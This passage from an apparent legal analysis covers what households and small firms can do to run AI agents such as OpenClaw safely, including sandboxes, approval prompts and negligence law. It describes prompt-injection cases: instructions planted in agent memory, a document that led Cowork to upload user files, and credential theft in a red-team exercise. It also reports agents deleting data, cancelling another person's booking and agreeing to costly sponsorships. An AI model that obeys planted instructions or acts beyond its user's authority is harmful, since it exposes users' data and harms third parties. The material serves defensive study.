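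## Singapore's OpenClaw guidance: which precautions a household or small firm can take

Households have no settled habits for running agents, so a judge could turn to the advice that several governments have published. On 14 May 2026 Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), released a case study called *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw*. It draws on the experience of two government agencies and of companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent that had experimented with the software. Because it addresses individuals as well as businesses, it is a useful guide to what an ordinary user could have done. The practices are voluntary, and IMDA says only that users "can consider adopting" them.

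### Vulnerabilities and inherited access

OpenClaw did not go through extensive security testing before its release, and people keep finding vulnerabilities in it. According to IMDA, the tracking service OpenCVE listed more than 400 related to the software by late April 2026. Over 100 were rated high severity and could lead to major damage such as data theft. More than ten were critical and could let a stranger take over the whole system remotely without logging in. The developers had released over 100 updates by then, so a user who installed them promptly would have faced far fewer than 400 vulnerabilities at once.

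Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, describe a flaw in versions older than 2026.1.29. A user who clicked on a malicious link could unknowingly send an attacker the token that controls the agent, and the attacker could then run any program on the user's computer. Updating fixes this in a few minutes and takes no skill, so it is hard to excuse a user who has ignored updates for months.

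By default, OpenClaw also inherits the privileges of the user account that installs it, so it can open any file the user can, including the keys and tokens it stores. Anyone who takes over the agent gets the same access. A parent who installs it on the family computer may therefore unintentionally give it access to an employer's documents and the local football club's accounts.

People other than the user can sometimes give the agent instructions. IMDA warns that in a shared channel, such as a firm's Slack workspace, OpenClaw may accept instructions from anyone who can post there. An attacker can also plant instructions in the notes the agent keeps between sessions, and restarting the agent doesn't remove them. In IMDA's example, one planted instruction is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and another is to copy any such collection to an external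 backup. Each looks sensible on its own, but when the user later asks for a financial report, the agent follows both and sends the data to the attacker.

### Malicious skills

Skills are the easiest way for a stranger to get into a home installation. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) reports that the security firm checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, and found 341 malicious ones, or 12 percent. By 16 February the marketplace had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones, or about 8 percent. Most of the first 341 were disguised as popular tools, such as a YouTube summariser or a cryptocurrency tracker, and came with instructions to first install another program, which stole passwords.

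A skill's popularity did not show that it was safe, because attackers inflated download figures and ratings to make their skills appear above the genuine ones. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a higher count of at least 1,184 malicious skills by 5 February and traces them to twelve publisher accounts. Attackers needed only a single file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill.

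A user who relies on one scanner to detect malicious skills could miss many of them. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis that used three scanners to check 67,453 skills submitted to ClawHub. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, over 80 percent were flagged by only one, and 0.69 percent by all three. Some of this disagreement may come from false alarms.

ClawHub added automatic screening after the February reports. Between February and May, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. One contained 22 megabytes of padding, which made it too large for many scanners to process. Another gave financial advice that always included its publisher's affiliate links. OpenClaw deleted all five once it knew about them. Five is a small number for a marketplace of ClawHub's size, so screening has probably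 made skills safer, but passing it does not prove that a skill is safe.

### Installations exposed to the internet

OpenClaw's control panel normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Some users open it to the internet so they can reach their agent from elsewhere, although the documentation recommends an encrypted connection for this. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January 2026, up from around 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most still required a token, which works like a password, for access.

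A password offers less reassurance if the software behind it is vulnerable. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that the security firm found more than 40,000 exposed installations in its first 24 hours of scanning and flagged 35.4 percent of them as vulnerable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives 63 percent for the same research. The firm updated its figures every 15 minutes, so the two percentages may come from different times, but neither measures how likely a particular user was to be attacked. The magazine also reports that 549 of the installations were linked to earlier breaches.

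The number of OpenClaw installations visible to scanners seems to have fallen after the first warnings. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) compares SecurityScorecard's peak of 135,000 in February with 63,070 in a Censys search on 31 March. The figures come from different scanners, so the true fall may be larger or smaller. About half of the installations in March were on three Chinese cloud companies' servers, so the counts provide little information about people running an agent on a laptop at home.

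Those people start with the safe setting, so anyone who opens the panel to the internet would have trouble blaming the software.

### What the precautions cost

IMDA does not say what its precautions cost. The figures below are rough estimates for a home or small office, with an hour of the user's time valued at 30 dollars.

| Precaution | Rough cost | Skill needed | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
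| Spare computer | $600, or nothing for an old laptop | Basic | Household |
| Separate account on the same computer | Half an hour ($15) | Basic | Household |
| Narrow file access | Half an hour ($15) | Basic | Household |
| Dedicated credentials | 15 minutes per service ($7.50) | Basic | Household |
| Approval for irreversible actions | An hour ($30), then seconds each time | Basic if the product offers it | Household, with a suitable product |
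| Trusted skills only | 10 minutes per skill ($5) | Basic, but programming to inspect the code | Household, in part |
| Permanent logs | 15 minutes ($7.50) | Editing a settings file | Small firm or confident householder |
| No long unsupervised runs | No money, but less convenience | None | Household |
| Outbound network filtering | $500 or more, plus upkeep | Network administration | Specialist |
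| Credential vault | $500 or more, plus upkeep | Network administration | Specialist |
| Testing | An hour ($30) for simple checks, days for a full test | Basic to expert | Household, in part |

Some people can't complete even the basic steps. According to Zheng and colleagues, users without technical knowledge don't understand the warnings, can't find clear instructions, and may be unable to follow the ones they do find. The time in the table is for someone who can create a user account without help. A person who can't may need help from a friend or a paid technician, which raises the cost, but seldom beyond a hundred dollars or so.

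### Limiting what the agent can reach

IMDA advises against installing OpenClaw on a main computer that holds sensitive data, and suggests a dedicated device or a rented cloud server instead. An attacker who takes over the agent then finds only what the user put there. An old laptop, erased first, is often enough, because the model usually runs on a provider's servers and the agent software needs little computing power.

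A separate user account on the same computer is a cheaper alternative to a spare computer. OpenClaw then runs with that account's privileges instead of the owner's, provided that the new account has no administrator rights and cannot open the owner's files. The separation is weaker than with a spare computer, since a flaw in the operating system might let an attacker cross from one account to the other. Both measures are much less useful if the user logs the agent in to the family's main email account, because the most sensitive material is often there rather than on the disk.

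Users can limit the agent to the files it needs. A bookkeeper, for example, can copy one client's invoices into a folder and give the agent access to only that folder, so a mistake cannot affect the other clients or destroy the originals. IMDA also recommends limiting what the agent may do within each application, such as letting it read a calendar but not change it, though not every application offers this. IMDA's advice to run several agents with narrow jobs is less practical for a household, since a second agent doubles the number of updates, but a firm might use one agent to answer customers and another to handle the accounts.

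Dedicated credentials are logins that only the agent uses. A family can create an email account for its agent and share one calendar with that account. If something goes wrong, they can cancel the agent's login without changing their own passwords, and they can see from the records which messages the agent sent. IMDA advises replacing the agent's keys regularly, and immediately if a skill turns out to be malicious. But a dedicated login doesn't prevent all harm. In the Melbourne gym case, an ordinary member's login was enough to remove a stranger from the waiting list, and PocketOS's agent used a token that nobody had meant it to find.

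### Approval, skills and supervision

Human approval does the most to protect people who have no connection with the user. IMDA recommends that a human review high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments, deleting critical data and sending messages to outsiders on an organisation's behalf. It advises enforcing this through the software where possible rather than relying on written instructions like Summer Yue's. If the product has no suitable setting, a householder can sometimes get the same result by withholding a permission. For example, if an agent can save draft emails but not send them, the user has to send each one.

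Deciding which skills to trust is harder. IMDA looks for public source code, a known publisher or a verifiable record of how the skill was built, and advises avoiding skills that ask for more access than their purpose requires. Most householders can't read the code, but they can install only the skills they need, check who published them, and refuse any that require installing another program first. Koi offers a free tool for checking skills, and Zheng and colleagues built one that also helps users correct unsafe settings. Both tools are themselves skills, so users have to decide whether to trust them too, and Koi has found malware posing as security scanners.

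Leaving an agent unattended for shorter periods gives mistakes and attacks less time to get worse. IMDA singles out agents that can run commands or use accounts for this precaution. It is free, but unattended work is much of what people want from OpenClaw. A user can keep some of that benefit by letting the agent do only harmless work overnight, such as collecting news articles, and leaving anything that affects other people for the morning.

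Logs help a user notice trouble before it spreads and later prove what happened, though they don't prevent the first accident. OpenClaw keeps its transcripts on the disk, as Gruber and Hilgert found, but IMDA warns that by default OpenClaw writes its log files to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart. Someone comfortable with a settings file can change the folder in a few minutes. A firm should also copy the logs to a place the agent cannot reach, since an attacker who controls the agent could otherwise alter them.

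### Precautions for specialists

Outbound network filtering sends all of the agent's internet traffic through a separate program called a proxy, which blocks addresses the user has not approved. If a malicious skill collects a client's passwords, the proxy can stop it from sending them to the thief. IMDA prefers this to a simple firewall list because a proxy can also inspect requests and limit their number. Setting it up requires someone who understands networks. It works much better for an agent with a fixed job than for one that browses freely, because a browsing agent needs access to so many addresses that the filter blocks little. Filtering also would not have helped the gym member, because the agent acted through a website it had good reason to visit.

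A credential vault keeps passwords hidden from the agent. The agent sends a request containing a placeholder, and a separate service replaces it with the real password just before the request leaves. An attacker who tricks the agent into revealing its data gets the placeholder instead of the password, but may still be able to make the agent misuse the account. Storing passwords in OpenClaw itself does not give the same protection. The secret store in version 2.0, released in August 2026, does not encrypt them on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register.

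Anyone can test an agent by filling a folder with worthless files, asking it to "clean up the folder" (IMDA's example), and checking whether it shows a preview and waits before deleting them. The user can also refuse permission and check that the agent stops, or ask it to open a file it should not be able to reach. But testing against the many forms of prompt injection takes security expertise. A firm with two employees cannot reasonably do that itself, but it can choose a product whose maker has done so and published the results.

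### Working out which precautions are worth the money

Hand's formula can show which of these precautions a court might expect. If a precaution costs B and reduces the probability of a loss L from P₁ to P₂, it is worth taking when

B < (P₁ − P₂) × L,

or, put another way, when the reduction in probability is greater than B / L. All the figures that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often personal agents cause losses of this kind.

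Suppose that a householder keeps a football club's accounts on the family computer, and that losing them would cost the club 5,000 dollars. A separate user account for the agent takes 15 dollars of time. It is justified if it cuts the risk by more than

15 / 5,000 = 0.003,

which is 0.3 percentage points, or about one chance in 333. For an agent that can otherwise open every file on the computer, that is easy to believe. A spare computer for 600 dollars has to achieve much more:

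600 / 5,000 = 0.12.

Few people would accept that a spare computer lowers the risk to the club by 12 percentage points, so a court should not expect the householder to buy one. A small firm with customer data on the same machine is in a different position. If a leak would cost its customers 200,000 dollars, the threshold for the same computer is

600 / 200,000 = 0.003,

and 0.3 points are enough again.

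The value of a precaution also depends on which others are already in place. Suppose the risk is 2 percent with no precautions, 0.5 percent with a separate account, and 0.1 percent with a spare computer. Once the account is in place, the computer reduces the risk by only 0.4 percentage points. For the club, that reduction is worth 0.004 × 5,000 = 20 dollars, far less than the computer's price. For the firm's customers, it is worth 0.004 × 200,000 = 800 dollars, so the firm should still buy the computer. If the percentages are yearly risks, the case is stronger, because a computer that lasts three years costs only 200 dollars a year.

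L includes only losses to other people, so the loss of the householder's own photographs doesn't count. If an agent writes to strangers, half an hour spent on its approval settings protects other people more than any amount of hardware.

### Advice from Australia, China and the Netherlands

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, was stricter than IMDA about what individuals should use agents for. In advice dated 11 August 2026, responding to the gym case, it told them to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and not to give them broad access or decision-making authority. The agency labelled the page for families and small businesses, among others, and promised more guidance for individuals.

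The Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand had set out the same limits three months earlier in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The document advises organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, and even to consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive task instead of automating it. But the Directorate labelled it for government and large organisations, so it would be unfair to expect a florist to have read it in May. It is much more reasonable to expect a florist who runs an agent to follow the short page from August.

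China's advice is closer to household instructions. According to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, the national computer emergency centre and an industry association told ordinary users in March to run OpenClaw on a dedicated device, a virtual machine or a container, and to keep it off their everyday work computers. They also told users to run it without administrator rights, keep private data away from it and install updates. Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) reports that a vulnerability database under the industry ministry had issued "six dos and six don'ts" earlier that month, including granting only the permissions needed and strictly limiting internet exposure.

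China and Singapore give different advice on how to isolate an agent. The Chinese authorities list a virtual machine or container as an alternative to a separate device, while IMDA warns that basic versions of these may not isolate an agent well enough without further safeguards. A householder who chose a virtual machine could therefore be following China's advice and still be criticised on the basis of Singapore's. Since specialists disagree, a court should be slow to call that choice careless.

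A draft guide from China's cyber security standards body also covers removing an agent, according to MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026). IMDA's list has no equivalent step. Removal guidance is useful because a user who deletes the software without cancelling its credentials leaves them active.

The Dutch data protection authority called OpenClaw a "Trojan horse" in February 2026 and urged users and companies not to run such tools on sensitive systems (MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026)). This warning could matter more to a Dutch firm than Singapore's advice, because the authority also enforces the General Data Protection Regulation.

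Taken literally, some of this advice would rule out most of what personal agents do. IMDA tells individuals to avoid using OpenClaw for financial transactions or sensitive personal data, which excludes buying a train ticket and reading most people's email. An agency that recommends caution doesn't do the extra work this leaves people with, but Hand's formula counts that work as part of the burden of taking precautions. Still, in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University suggests that the average user might want to avoid OpenClaw because its security problems are too complex for most users to understand fully.

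### How a court might use official advice

Official advice can influence a negligence case without binding the judge, as Britain's Highway Code does. Some of the Code's rules repeat legal requirements, but many are only advice. Under section 38 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, breaking an advisory rule is not in itself an offence, but either side in court may rely on the breach as tending to show who was liable. In *Powell v Phillips* (1972), a car hit a pedestrian who had ignored the Code's advice about walking on a road at night. The English Court of Appeal held that breaching the Code created no presumption of negligence and was only one circumstance to consider.

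American courts often treat voluntary safety codes similarly. In *McComish v. DeSoi* (1964), New Jersey's Supreme Court let a jury consider construction safety codes that lacked the force of law as evidence of what reasonable care required. No statute gives IMDA's case study the status of the Highway Code, so in England or America a claimant would probably need an expert witness to explain it and show that it reflects what careful users do.

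A claimant could use the advice to help show that a danger was foreseeable. By June 2026, regulators and security firms had described hundreds of malicious skills, so a user who installed an unknown skill that month could hardly call such skills unheard of. The advice could also help show that a precaution was practical, since a government that recommends a separate account to ordinary people evidently thinks they can set one up.

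Users can also cite the advice to defend their conduct. IMDA accepts that an agent may fully automate low-risk activities, which supports a user who let one add appointments to a calendar without asking. But following the advice would not guarantee that the defence succeeds. If a user's agent has already misbehaved in a way the guidance doesn't cover, a reasonable person would also respond to that.

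The weight of the advice should depend on whom it addresses and when it appeared. MLex's *Singapore uses OpenClaw case study to signal AI governance risks* (2026) interprets the case study as a sign of what regulators will expect from companies, and IMDA calls for stronger safeguards in business use than in personal experiments. A court in Singapore would have more reason than one in Ohio to assume that a local firm knew about the advice. Courts would also have to use the version that existed when the user acted. Six days after the case study appeared, IMDA announced an update to the broader framework behind it, with more than ten further case studies and new best practices (Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*).

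"Best practice" is also a higher standard than reasonable care. A householder can take reasonable care without a proxy or credential vault, even though IMDA recommends them. But if a particular use would be unsafe for other people without them, lack of skill is no excuse. A treasurer who cannot protect the club's bank login from an agent can choose not to give the agent the login, which requires no setup.

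The failure to take a precaution must also have caused the harm. If an agent sends a customer a defamatory message, the relevant precaution is requiring someone to approve messages before they are sent, rather than filtering network traffic.

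## Sandboxes and approval prompts: what consumer products do by default

Most of the precautions on Singapore's list are left to the user, but some products handle part of this work by default. They may run the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, accounts and network addresses it can reach, or show approval prompts before certain actions. Products differ widely in which of these they turn on, and that affects how much a court could fairly expect of their users.

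### Four ways to isolate an agent

If a malicious skill contains instructions for an agent to find the passwords stored on a computer and send them to a stranger, how far the agent gets depends on how the product isolates it.

In the lightest method, the operating system restricts a program by checking each request to open a file or connect to an address against a set of rules. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's Codex can both work this way. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can change files only in the folder where the user is working and can connect only to approved domains. They can still read almost every other file on the computer unless the user excludes some folders, so the agent could find the passwords but would have trouble sending them anywhere. The sandbox covers only shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system)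 and the programs they start. When Claude controls the screen, it does so on the user's real desktop.

A container gives the agent its own set of files, so the agent cannot see the rest of the disk unless the user connects a folder to the container. Containers usually share the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let an attacker out. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes an optional container with no network connection. Inside it, the malicious skill would not have access to the user's passwords, and could not send them anywhere if it did. But OpenClaw's main program runs outside the container, and users can exempt particular tools from it.

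A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, with its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the software running the virtual machine. Anthropic chose this method for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work whose typical user cannot judge a shell command. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the virtual machine can access only the folders the user selects, and that the user's credentials stay outside it. One setting lets the agent change files but not delete them. But early versions of Cowork were unusable if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model outside and left only code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software could not monitor what the agent did inside the virtual machine.

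The strongest separation comes from running the agent on a different computer. Codex can run on OpenAI's servers, where it has no access to the user's machine. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that this service makes the secrets a user supplies available during set-up and removes them before the agent starts work. A spare laptop gives similar protection, except that it usually shares a home network with the family's other devices.

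Isolation can work even when someone deceives the user. In a security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague instructions to paste into Claude Code. The instructions mixed routine steps with one that told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts, since the request appeared to come from its user. A sandbox that hid the file or blocked the address would have stopped all 24.

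### Misuse of an account the agent is allowed to use

None of the four methods can stop an agent from misusing an account that its user has connected. OpenClaw could have deleted Summer Yue's inbox just as easily from a virtual machine or a separate laptop. Browser agents such as Perplexity's Comet are especially hard to contain because they work in accounts their users have already logged in to.

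Permitted addresses create the same problem. An outside researcher showed Anthropic how to steal files from Cowork by placing a document with hidden instructions in the user's folder. The document also contained a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. Cowork's network filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own address, which Cowork needs to function. Anthropic has since made the filter reject requests carrying any key but the user's, and it now treats approving an address as permitting everything an agent could do there.

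A sandbox mainly protects what is on the computer, including any clients' files. Someone who lets an agent connect to an email service also lets it email anyone, unless a limit within the account or an approval prompt prevents it.

### Default settings in 2026

| Product | Date of the settings | Sandbox | Network access | What needs the user's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | May to August 2026 | Off | Open | No commands on the user's computer |
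| Claude Code | May 2026 for the sandbox, August 2026 for approvals | Off | Open, but a second model checks requests | Actions after repeated blocks by that model |
| Codex on the user's computer | June 2026 | On | Off | Network access and changes outside the working folder |
| Claude Cowork | Spring 2026 | On (virtual machine) | Approved addresses only | The user chooses the folders instead of judging each command |

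OpenClaw has the loosest settings. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* described running commands without any prompt, which the project calls YOLO mode, as the default. For coding agents, *Permission modes* recommends the stricter "auto" setting, which runs commands on an approved list at once, has a second model review the rest, and sends uncertain cases to the user. The July edition of *Exec approvals* adds a sensible rule for users who have turned prompts on. If a command needs approval and no one can be reached, it does not run.

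Version 2.0, released in August, added a sandbox for untrusted code that was also off by default, according to ClawBeat. The older container takes some skill to set up, because the user has to build it with typed commands before OpenClaw can run anything in it.

Claude Code used to ask before running most commands or changing files. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, a second model checks the riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond the user's request. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In late October the company began extending auto mode to most of its other Claude apps.

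The sandbox is a separate setting that users can combine with auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. In May, users still had to turn it on themselves. If the sandbox could not start, for example because a Linux computer lacked a necessary package, Claude Code displayed a warning and ran commands without the sandbox.

Codex is stricter. Besides the limits in the table, it recommends read-only access in folders with no version history, where a bad change would be hard to reverse. Its web search normally uses a stored index instead of live pages, which reduces the risk of prompt injection. People who want a similar network limit for Claude Code can run it in a Docker sandbox, which blocks outgoing connections unless a rule allows them (Docker's *Default security posture*).

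Microsoft was also cautious when it began testing agent features in Windows 11 in late 2025. The features were off by default, only an administrator could turn them on, and agents ran under their own accounts with access to a limited set of folders.

Codex's default settings protect users fairly well, while OpenClaw's offer hardly any protection. Users who keep the defaults depend on the developer's choices, much as people who never changed their router's password depended on the manufacturer's.

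### How people answer approval prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent. Most commands are harmless and should be approved, so high approval rates do not prove that people are careless. Anthropic paid for an experiment to find out whether people were reading the prompts.

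A research company recruited 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session in a test environment, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused less often as they grew used to approving. About 17 percent refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent did after 50 or more prompts.

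Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers stopped only six of the 116 that it let through. A person who reviewed every action as well would therefore have added little safety, at least if they were as inattentive as these testers.

These results warrant caution because Anthropic published them to explain why it was replacing prompts, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose. A bookkeeper who could see a client's name in the command might well read it more closely. No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment.

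People do pay attention to some prompts. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3 percent of its requests to take a single action. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found a similar contrast in over 25 million browser security warnings. Chrome users clicked past 70 percent of warnings about a website's encryption but fewer than a quarter of those about malware or phishing. The content of a prompt therefore matters, as well as how often it appears. Hardly anyone can judge a long shell command at a glance, but anyone can decide whether an agent should cancel another gym member's reservation.

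In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This is a reasonable way to supervise a slow task if the user is watching and would recognise a mistake, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which was deleted in nine seconds.

Others stop the prompts altogether. By June 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had bypassed the checks at some point or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Many users had also written rules that let the software run any program in a language such as Python without asking. These rules are broader than they sound, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can.

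A sandbox reduces the number of approval prompts, because the agent can work freely inside it and has to ask only when it needs something outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84 percent in the company's own use. If users behave like the testers, though, fewer prompts would at best raise the share of dangerous commands they catch from 5 to 17 percent, so most of the benefit comes from the sandbox itself rather than from fewer prompts.

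Automatic review also has gaps. In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and auto mode missed 17 percent of them. In those misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" some work, for instance, does not obviously include erasing its history. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

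It also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. People who chose auto mode may have been doing different work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

A user sued for negligence could argue more convincingly that they took reasonable care if they showed that the agent asked for approval rarely, in words they understood, and about actions that could hurt others. They could not prove reasonable care merely by showing that the prompts were on.

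### The T.J. Hooper and precautions that few people take

Many users have neither a sandbox nor useful prompts, and they might argue that the law cannot require precautions most people don't take. *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Hand's 1932 decision on tugs without working radios, is the leading American case rejecting that argument.

Four other tugs had received the forecast and taken shelter. The two that lost their barges, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, had only their masters' private radios, and neither worked.

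The trial judge found that tugs customarily carried radios. Hand disagreed, because only one company supplied them and the others left crews to provide their own. He still held the two tugs unseaworthy, because a suitable set cost little and was reasonably reliable, and tugs towing barges had a particular need for forecasts. He wrote that courts decide what care requires, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

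A sandbox meets most of Hand's conditions when the defendant is a provider. Codex turns one on for every user, and Anthropic has published the code for its own sandbox for others to use. Limiting network access is also practical for serious work, since OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* reports that the company does not let Codex connect freely to the internet in its own use. A provider that leaves each user to assemble a sandbox is much like the tug companies that expected their crews to bring radios.

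OpenClaw's developers have one good answer, which is that an assistant with no network connection can't read email or book a train, whereas a tug with a radio could still tow. That justifies leaving the network open for some tasks, but it is a poor reason for giving the agent every file on the computer and letting it run commands without asking.

The burden on users depends on the product. A software firm that runs Claude Code on a Mac can turn on the sandbox with one typed command, and a court could reasonably expect it to, even if its competitors don't. Building a container for OpenClaw is beyond many householders, who would do better to keep other people's files off the machine or choose a different agent. The radios on the tugs Hooper and Montrose were useless because nobody had kept them working. Similarly, a user who ignored a warning that Claude Code's sandbox had failed to start could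 not claim to have taken the precaution of using one.

Hand's reasoning can be taken too far, because almost any precaution seems a small burden after an accident. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington State Supreme Court held two eye doctors liable for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test. Doctors did not routinely test people under 40, of whom about one in 25,000 had the disease. Each test cost very little, but doctors would have had to test about 25,000 people to find one case.

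Approval prompts are similar. Suppose that an agent asks 100 questions a day, that each takes five seconds to read properly, and that the user works 250 days a year and values an hour at 30 dollars. The yearly burden is

B = 100 × 5 × 250 / 3,600 × 30 ≈ 1,042 dollars.

If a sandbox removes 84 percent of the prompts, the burden falls to about 167 dollars. Before expecting a user to read every prompt, a court should ask whether the product could have shown fewer.

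### A standard for developers

*Acting with AI* proposes a Reasonable Agent Standard that would place much of the duty on developers. An agent would have to describe any high-risk action and get the user's confirmation before taking it. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, affect third parties, involve significant money or have legal consequences. When giving advice, the agent would have to show its sources and how certain it is. On long tasks it would have to check periodically that it was still doing what the user wanted, and the developer would have to keep records that nobody could secretly alter. If those records were missing, a court could infer that they would have counted against whoever controlled them.

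One of the paper's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about 31,000 dollars. He said he could not pay that, and ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Under the proposed standard, the agent should have woken him or waited.

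The paper points out that existing products ask users about technical risks, such as a command that needs the network, more than about legal ones. A sandbox treats an email that accepts a sponsorship like any other email. Codex partly closes this gap by always asking for approval before it uses a connected app's tool that is labelled destructive. But the tool's maker has to supply the label, and the maker of the Melbourne gym's booking software would probably not have labelled its cancel button as a danger to other members.

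A court would find this standard easier to apply than one that required it to judge how well a model had reasoned, because it can check whether the product showed a confirmation prompt. But the experiment with paid testers exposes a weakness, since a developer could comply by requesting confirmation for everything and leave users too bored to read the prompts. The standard would need to consider whether people notice them.

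The paper is also generous to users, because it treats someone who sets only a goal like the customer of an independent contractor. Heyneman did not choose how the agent negotiated, but somebody had connected it to an account it could use to make promises.

### Safe harbours

Rachum-Twaig proposes a safe harbour, a set of precautions that protects whoever takes them from a presumption of fault. The proposal would assign each precaution to whoever is best placed to take it. A designer can build an emergency brake, but the user may have to press it. Summer Yue's agent had no brake that worked from her phone. The right to stop a robot does not excuse stopping it carelessly, since a shutdown at the wrong moment can also cause harm.

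Rachum-Twaig accepts that users may be liable to strangers, and partly to blame for their own losses, because an AI system's behaviour depends on how people use it. A user who left the product's protections on and installed its updates could still be liable if the injured person proved some other carelessness, such as connecting a client's bank account for no good reason.

A list of approved precautions may become outdated. A legislature writing one in 2025 might well have included human approval of every command, which looked like weak protection by August 2026. Legislatures would be wiser to specify the result, for example that an agent must not irreversibly change other people's records without effective review, and let regulators update the list of acceptable methods.

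### Users who switch protections off

The usual objection to such duties is that the choice belongs to the user. In *Safer Than YOLO*, OpenClaw's developers say they want to protect people "without taking away operator choice", so they offer the reviewed setting but do not make it the default. They describe running without prompts as useful where the environment is already safe.

This defence is strongest for products that start with protections on. A person who installs OpenClaw and leaves its settings alone has not decided to do without a sandbox, and may not know one exists. A user also cannot accept risks on other people's behalf. Heyneman could accept the risk that an agent would waste his own money, but not the risk that it might damage a stranger's reputation.

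*Acting with AI* takes a similar view of autonomous modes. If the product explained the risk and the user knowingly turned off its checks, the user should bear more of the blame. The developer would still be responsible if permission to "send replies autonomously" let the agent publish false accusations about someone.

New York courts have divided responsibility in this way for machines with missing guards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and an employee injured his hand. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, because the employer had substantially altered the machine. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a grocery store had removed the guard from a meat grinder. The same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the danger of using a machine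 without its guard. A jury divided the blame between the two companies, with 95 percent going to the store and 5 percent to the manufacturer.

Software makers can't rely on the first of these cases as easily, because they supply the option that turns the protection off. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the New York court allowed a claim over a forklift whose overhead guard was designed to come off. Codex's full-access option is like that removable guard, but OpenAI puts "dangerously" in the option's name and marks it as not recommended, which does much to satisfy the duty to warn.

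Those warnings count against the user. Someone who types a command containing the word "dangerously" will find it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" in the middle of a task has less clearly chosen to take a risk, and someone who allows all Python programs may not realise how much that permits. A court could expect a software firm to understand the Python permission but expect less of a florist.

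Turning a protection off can be reasonable. OpenAI's documentation suggests giving the agent full access inside a container if the user intends the container to be the boundary, since a second sandbox may not work there. It also warns that a malicious project could still steal anything in the container, so the user should keep clients' passwords out of it. Replacing manual approval with auto mode is equally defensible for routine work, because the available evidence suggests that auto mode is safer.

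Turning off a protection matters only if doing so contributed to the harm. Suppose a landlord turns off Codex's sandbox to install a program. If the agent later sends a tenant an insulting email through a connected account, the missing sandbox is irrelevant. If the agent instead deletes a folder of tenants' records outside its working folder, the missing sandbox is probably the most important fact in the case. The landlord could have turned it back on after the installation.

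## Agents on open-weight models run at home

Most of the agents described so far send their work to a model on a provider's servers. The same software can also use an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download and run on their own hardware. When the user runs the model this way, only the user supervises the agent, and there may be nobody else to sue if it harms someone.

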